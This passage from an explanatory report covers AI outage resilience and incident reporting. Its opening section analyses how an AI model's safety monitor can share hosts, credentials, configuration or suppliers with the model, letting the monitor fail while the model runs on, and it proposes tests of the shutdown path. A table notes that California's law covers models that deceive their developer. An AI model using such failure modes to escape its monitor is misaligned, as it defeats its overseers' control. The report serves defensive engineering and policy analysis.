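### Whether the monitor depends on the model

All these figures assume that the monitor's failures have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. To test that assumption, an engineer can list what the two share, as for any other pair of components:

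| Shared item | What could go wrong | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The model uses so much memory that the monitor stops, while the model continues | Run the monitor on another machine |
| Credentials | An account used by the model can also change the monitor's settings, so one mistake affects both | Use separate accounts with separate permissions |
| Configuration | One faulty update gives the model more access and turns off an alarm | Release the changes separately and test the monitor after each |
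| Supplier | Both products have the same defect, or one update changes both | Use another supplier or a different kind of check |

A model and its monitor can sometimes share a component safely. If both run on one machine and it loses power, both stop, and the model can do no harm while it is off. Separate power supplies could be worse, because the monitor could lose power while the model kept running. The engineer needs to find anything that could disable the monitor but leave the model working. It is bad for the monitor to depend on the model, but it is usually good for the model to depend on the monitor, as it does when the monitor has to keep renewing the model's permission to run.

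Even a rare shared cause can outweigh all the benefits of frequent testing. Suppose that 1% of the model's dangerous actions result from faulty updates that also disable the monitor. The monitor's unavailability with daily tests is only 0.05%, but the chance that it is down when the model does something dangerous is:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0005) = 1.05%

That is 21 times as high, and hourly testing would barely reduce it. Releasing updates to the model and the monitor separately could remove most of it.

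The supplier is the hardest shared item to check. A customer who uses Microsoft's filter with a model hosted by Microsoft can use separate accounts for them, but cannot easily tell which machines or software the two share. Buying the monitor from another company helps, but different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may approve what it should have stopped. A fixed rule, such as a limit on an agent's daily spending, has its own weaknesses but does not depend on a model's judgement.

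Separate companies can also rely on the same outside evaluator to test their models. Test incidents that Meta and Google disclosed in 2026, for example, involved the same evaluator. A shared evaluator makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in its methods or equipment could affect every company that uses it.

An operator can find some shared dependencies by switching off the monitor in a test system and watching what the model does. If the model should stop but keeps running, the shutdown path does not work. The operator can then turn the monitor back on and test other faults by overloading the model's machine, letting a test credential expire, or loading an invalid settings file. After each fault, the monitor should still raise an alarm, or the model should stop.

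## What AI incident reporting captures

When an AI service fails, the first official public record is usually an entry on the provider's status page. The provider may then choose to publish a detailed explanation. Several laws require reports of AI incidents, but most define an incident by the harm it causes. An outage that stops three competing services at once may therefore never be reported to a regulator.

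### What status pages can support

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic began investigating errors at 15:29 UTC, identified the problem by 15:54, had a fix in place by 16:32 and declared the incident resolved at 16:51. Anthropic's status entry, *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026), lists five affected products but does not give the cause.

*FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that collects entries like this one and calculates statistics from them. By 10 January 2025 it had gathered 792 reports: 414 from OpenAI, 225 from Anthropic, 94 from the image-generation company Stability AI and 59 from Character.AI. The tool measures the time between each company's incidents and the time recovery takes, from "investigating" to "resolved". By that second measure, Anthropic's incident on 6 May lasted 82 minutes.

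The tool also counts how many of a company's products fail together. Its results match Chu and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's products fail together more often than OpenAI's, but the two studies are not independent, because both used the companies' status pages and some researchers worked on both.

Status pages are good evidence that an outage happened and roughly how long it lasted, but weaker evidence for comparing companies. In the FAILS data, Character.AI and Stability AI went longer between incidents than OpenAI and Anthropic. Battaglini-Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because the smaller companies have simpler systems and fewer users, but those companies might also notice or publish fewer of their failures. The researchers warn that operators can miss incidents or choose not to disclose them.

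The reported times are also too rough to show which service failed first. For 3 September 2026, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but it quotes status times that have Claude's errors starting at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. If Claude failed first, Grok's failure cannot have caused Claude's, although something the two shared could have caused both. A seven-minute difference is too small to establish the order, since each company decides when its own incident began. OpenAI's routing error started at 14:43, but its status page gave 14:58 as the start of the incident, according to International Business Times.

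User complaints offer a partial check. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.72 million reports to Downdetector, where people report problems with online services. Major disruption days for leading AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the same quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had 2.

Those figures do not mean that Claude was 20 times less reliable, because a day counts as a major disruption only if reports exceed ten times the service's normal daily number. A service that normally gets 100 reports a day needs just over 1,000 to qualify, while one that normally gets 5,000 needs more than 50,000. Users can also blame the wrong service. On 3 September many people reported trouble with Gemini, but CircleID notes that Google's cloud status history shows no Gemini incident that day.

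Neither kind of record would reveal that two services share a data centre. A voluntary post-mortem could, and some are very informative. Anthropic explained how three infrastructure bugs had intermittently made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A simple check of whether Claude was responding would have missed those bugs. But the company's only public explanation for the 3 September outage was "infrastructure issue".

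### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures across companies. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors group news reports and other public accounts by incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in the news.

AI incident databases show what kinds of harm AI systems have caused, and they can include events that no law requires anyone to report. But they depend mostly on what journalists could find out. They are likely to include a robotaxi stoppage that blocks a city's streets, and unlikely to include a backup failure that nobody outside the company notices. If the companies involved don't name their hosting provider, it can't be listed in the database.

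Both also focus on harm from AI systems, which suits a case where a model gives dangerous medical advice. A power failure that stops a model from answering fits less well, even if thousands of businesses depend on that model.

### Legal duties

The main legal duties differ in what triggers a report and who receives it:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights rules, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No |
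| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | Certain catastrophic harms, injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only an anonymised yearly summary |
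| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Closely follows California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only a yearly summary |
| US standing order on automated vehicles (2025 version) | A crash within 30 seconds of the automated system being in use | 5 days if serious; monthly for most others | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Yes, with some details removed |
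| EU financial rules (DORA) | A major technology incident at a bank, insurer or other financial firm | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | The firm's financial regulator | Only anonymised yearly totals |

Article 73 is the closest of these to a nuclear operator's duty to report, because it specifically covers critical infrastructure. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus left the general start date unchanged. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), these rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until these rules start, Article 73 appears to have almost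 no systems to apply to. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

The Omnibus also changed which systems count as safety components. An AI system used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving efficiency, counts only if its failure would endanger health or safety. A waterworks that uses AI to save electricity on pumping would therefore need to know what depends on those pumps to tell whether the rules apply.

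A company that develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it normally reports incidents to the AI Office, but it reports those involving critical infrastructure to national authorities. If one cloud model disrupted waterworks in five countries, five authorities could each receive a report. They must notify the European Commission, which could then compare the reports.

DORA differs by placing reporting duties on the customer. Financial firms must report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support important functions. EU authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial sector, and supervise those directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or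 SpaceXAI.

### Testing the rules on two failures

The same questions apply to every rule. Would the outages of 3 September 2026 have been reportable, and would the report have identified any shared host? Would a robotaxi fleet stoppage without a crash have been reportable?

| Rule | Outages of 3 September | Who would report? | Would the report name a shared host? | Fleet stops without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
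| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Nobody | No report | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Almost certainly not | Nobody | No report | No |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody | No report | No |
| RAISE Act, if already in force | No | Nobody | No report | No |
| NHTSA order | No | Nobody | No report | No |
| DORA | Possibly | A financial firm that lost an important service | Only if the firm knew about it | No |

The Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act counts downtime as a possible "incident or malfunction", according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, but the downtime must also lead to one of the listed harms. An outage that ends within hours is unlikely to be an "irreversible" disruption, and there is no public evidence that anyone died or was seriously hurt when the services stopped working.

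A similar outage in 2028 could be reportable if, for example, a patient died because a hospital's high-risk triage system lost access to Claude and stopped working. Article 73 would require the triage system's provider to report the incident. The provider would know that Claude had become unavailable, but probably not which building Claude had been running in.

Under DORA, an incident normally counts as major if it affects an important service and passes at least two of several thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime and an effect in at least two EU countries. Suppose a bank used Claude to screen payments in France and Germany and had no backup. Claude's main incident on 3 September lasted nearly three hours, so the bank might have had to report it. A second bank that switched to another model after ten minutes would probably have had nothing to report, so a working backup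 can keep the original failure out of the record, as it can at nuclear plants.

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, also requires some cloud and data-centre operators to report serious interruptions. It probably would not cover a failure in Memphis, but that would depend on what services the operator sold in Europe.

The robotaxi result is more surprising, since a stopped fleet can block ambulances. The NHTSA order requires a report only after a crash, so it would not have covered the long stops in San Francisco in December 2025 unless they contributed to one. In Europe, Article 73 does not apply to cars, although separate vehicle-safety rules may require some reporting. American states can set their own conditions for robotaxi permits, and California's regulators have moved to collect data on stoppages as well as crashes. That data would fill much of this gap if it showed when many stops had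 the same cause.

### What the forms leave out

Even when a failure is reportable, other operators learn little from it if the form omits the dependency behind it. The European Commission's draft form for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the system's serial number, batch number and firmware version, which would help to trace a faulty batch of devices, but it has no field for the company that hosts the model.

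The table compares four kinds of record on the points that matter most for finding single points of failure:

| Information | Nuclear event report | Draft AI Act form | DORA report | Status page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function lost | Yes | In free text, plus a box for critical infrastructure | Yes | Affected products |
| Redundancy available at the time | Yes | No field | Whether the firm activated its continuity plan | Rarely |
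| Shared cause | Yes, with a box for common-cause failures | Only in free text | Root cause and any supplier responsible | Rarely |
| Other systems exposed | Partly | No field | Partly, with help from the supplier registers | Other products of the same company |

The provider could describe a shared host in the AI Act form's free-text section on causes, but nothing prompts it to. Even if two companies did so, a regulator would have to read every report closely to notice that they had mentioned the same building, perhaps under different names. The Commission has published a separate template for incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

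DORA comes closest to recording dependencies. If ten banks lose the same AI service, their regulators can use its registers to find other firms that rely on that service. But the registers may not identify the data centre. A bank can list Anthropic as a supplier without knowing which of Anthropic's hosts handles its requests, and the host may change from day to day.

### The case for dependency fields

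The best reason to make AI providers report their dependencies is that customers who pay for two services to protect against outages cannot find out on their own whether both run in the same building. The providers have little reason to tell them, especially if the answer would make the second subscription look less useful.

A failure at one host can stop two AI companies that rent machines there. If each company had to name the host and site in its report, a regulator could match the two reports in minutes. Requiring the host to file one report listing the affected tenants would be simpler still. SpaceXAI, for example, presumably knows which tenants its Memphis outage affected.

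For each major outage, the provider or host could report:

- which services stopped or gave wrong results
- which backups were available, and whether they worked
- which supplier, site, software or configuration the failed parts shared
- which other services depended on the same thing

A provider can answer the third question only if its own suppliers tell it what happened. The AI Act already requires companies that supply services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information the system's provider will receive. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking that rule, according to the Council of the EU. A similar rule could require hosts of AI services to explain outages to their tenants.

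### The objections

One objection to requiring a detailed report on every incident is the work involved. In the FAILS data, OpenAI and Anthropic together averaged about 230 status-page incidents a year. If each report took 50 hours to write, the total would be about 11,500 hours a year, or the work of six or seven full-time employees. Companies of that size could afford this, but smaller providers would find it harder, and the regulator would have to read hundreds of reports about brief errors that affected few people.

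A threshold would reduce the number of reports, but one that counted only outages users noticed would exclude cases where a backup worked or nearly failed. A better system would collect a short coded record of every sizeable failure, including those that a backup covered, and a full explanation of only the worst. The coded records would also let analysts calculate how often backups work.

A more serious objection is that a public list of which models run in which buildings would help attackers. Some of this information is already public. For example, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 was widely reported. But information about the power lines and control software that two sites share is usually not public. Companies could report such details confidentially, as financial firms do under DORA. The regulator would then have to protect a valuable database, and it could warn customers of a shared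 dependency only in general terms.

Companies also worry that customers would use the reports to sue them, which gives them a reason to write reports too vague to be useful. To reassure them, the Commission's draft form states that submitting it is not an admission that the system failed or caused the harm. This is weaker than the protection NASA's reporting system gives pilots, because it does not stop a regulator from imposing a fine. Protecting companies from all liability would go too far, since customers may have a fair claim for their losses. A reasonable compromise might be a rule that keeps the report itself out of lawsuits but lets customers prove their case in other ways.

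Confidential dependency reports seem worthwhile for large outages. The case for them is much weaker for brief errors at a small company, where a public status page is probably enough.

### Proposals so far

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, and the European Commission seeks to align its own approach with it, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The framework's 29 criteria are organised mainly around the harm and the AI system involved. It should make incidents easier to compare between countries, but it was not designed to trace shared infrastructure.

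In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt national safety requirements for advanced AI that include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). In November, Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed requiring companies to disclose AI-related risks. Press accounts of the two proposals do not mention shared hosts or backups.

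Warner also attributed the recent run of outages at large organisations to teams rushing to fix the hundreds of potential security weaknesses that AI tools were finding, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). This is plausible, because a hurried change can break a working system, but he gave no figures. If every outage report recorded what had changed beforehand and why, investigators could test his explanation by counting the outages that followed a security fix and comparing that number with earlier years.
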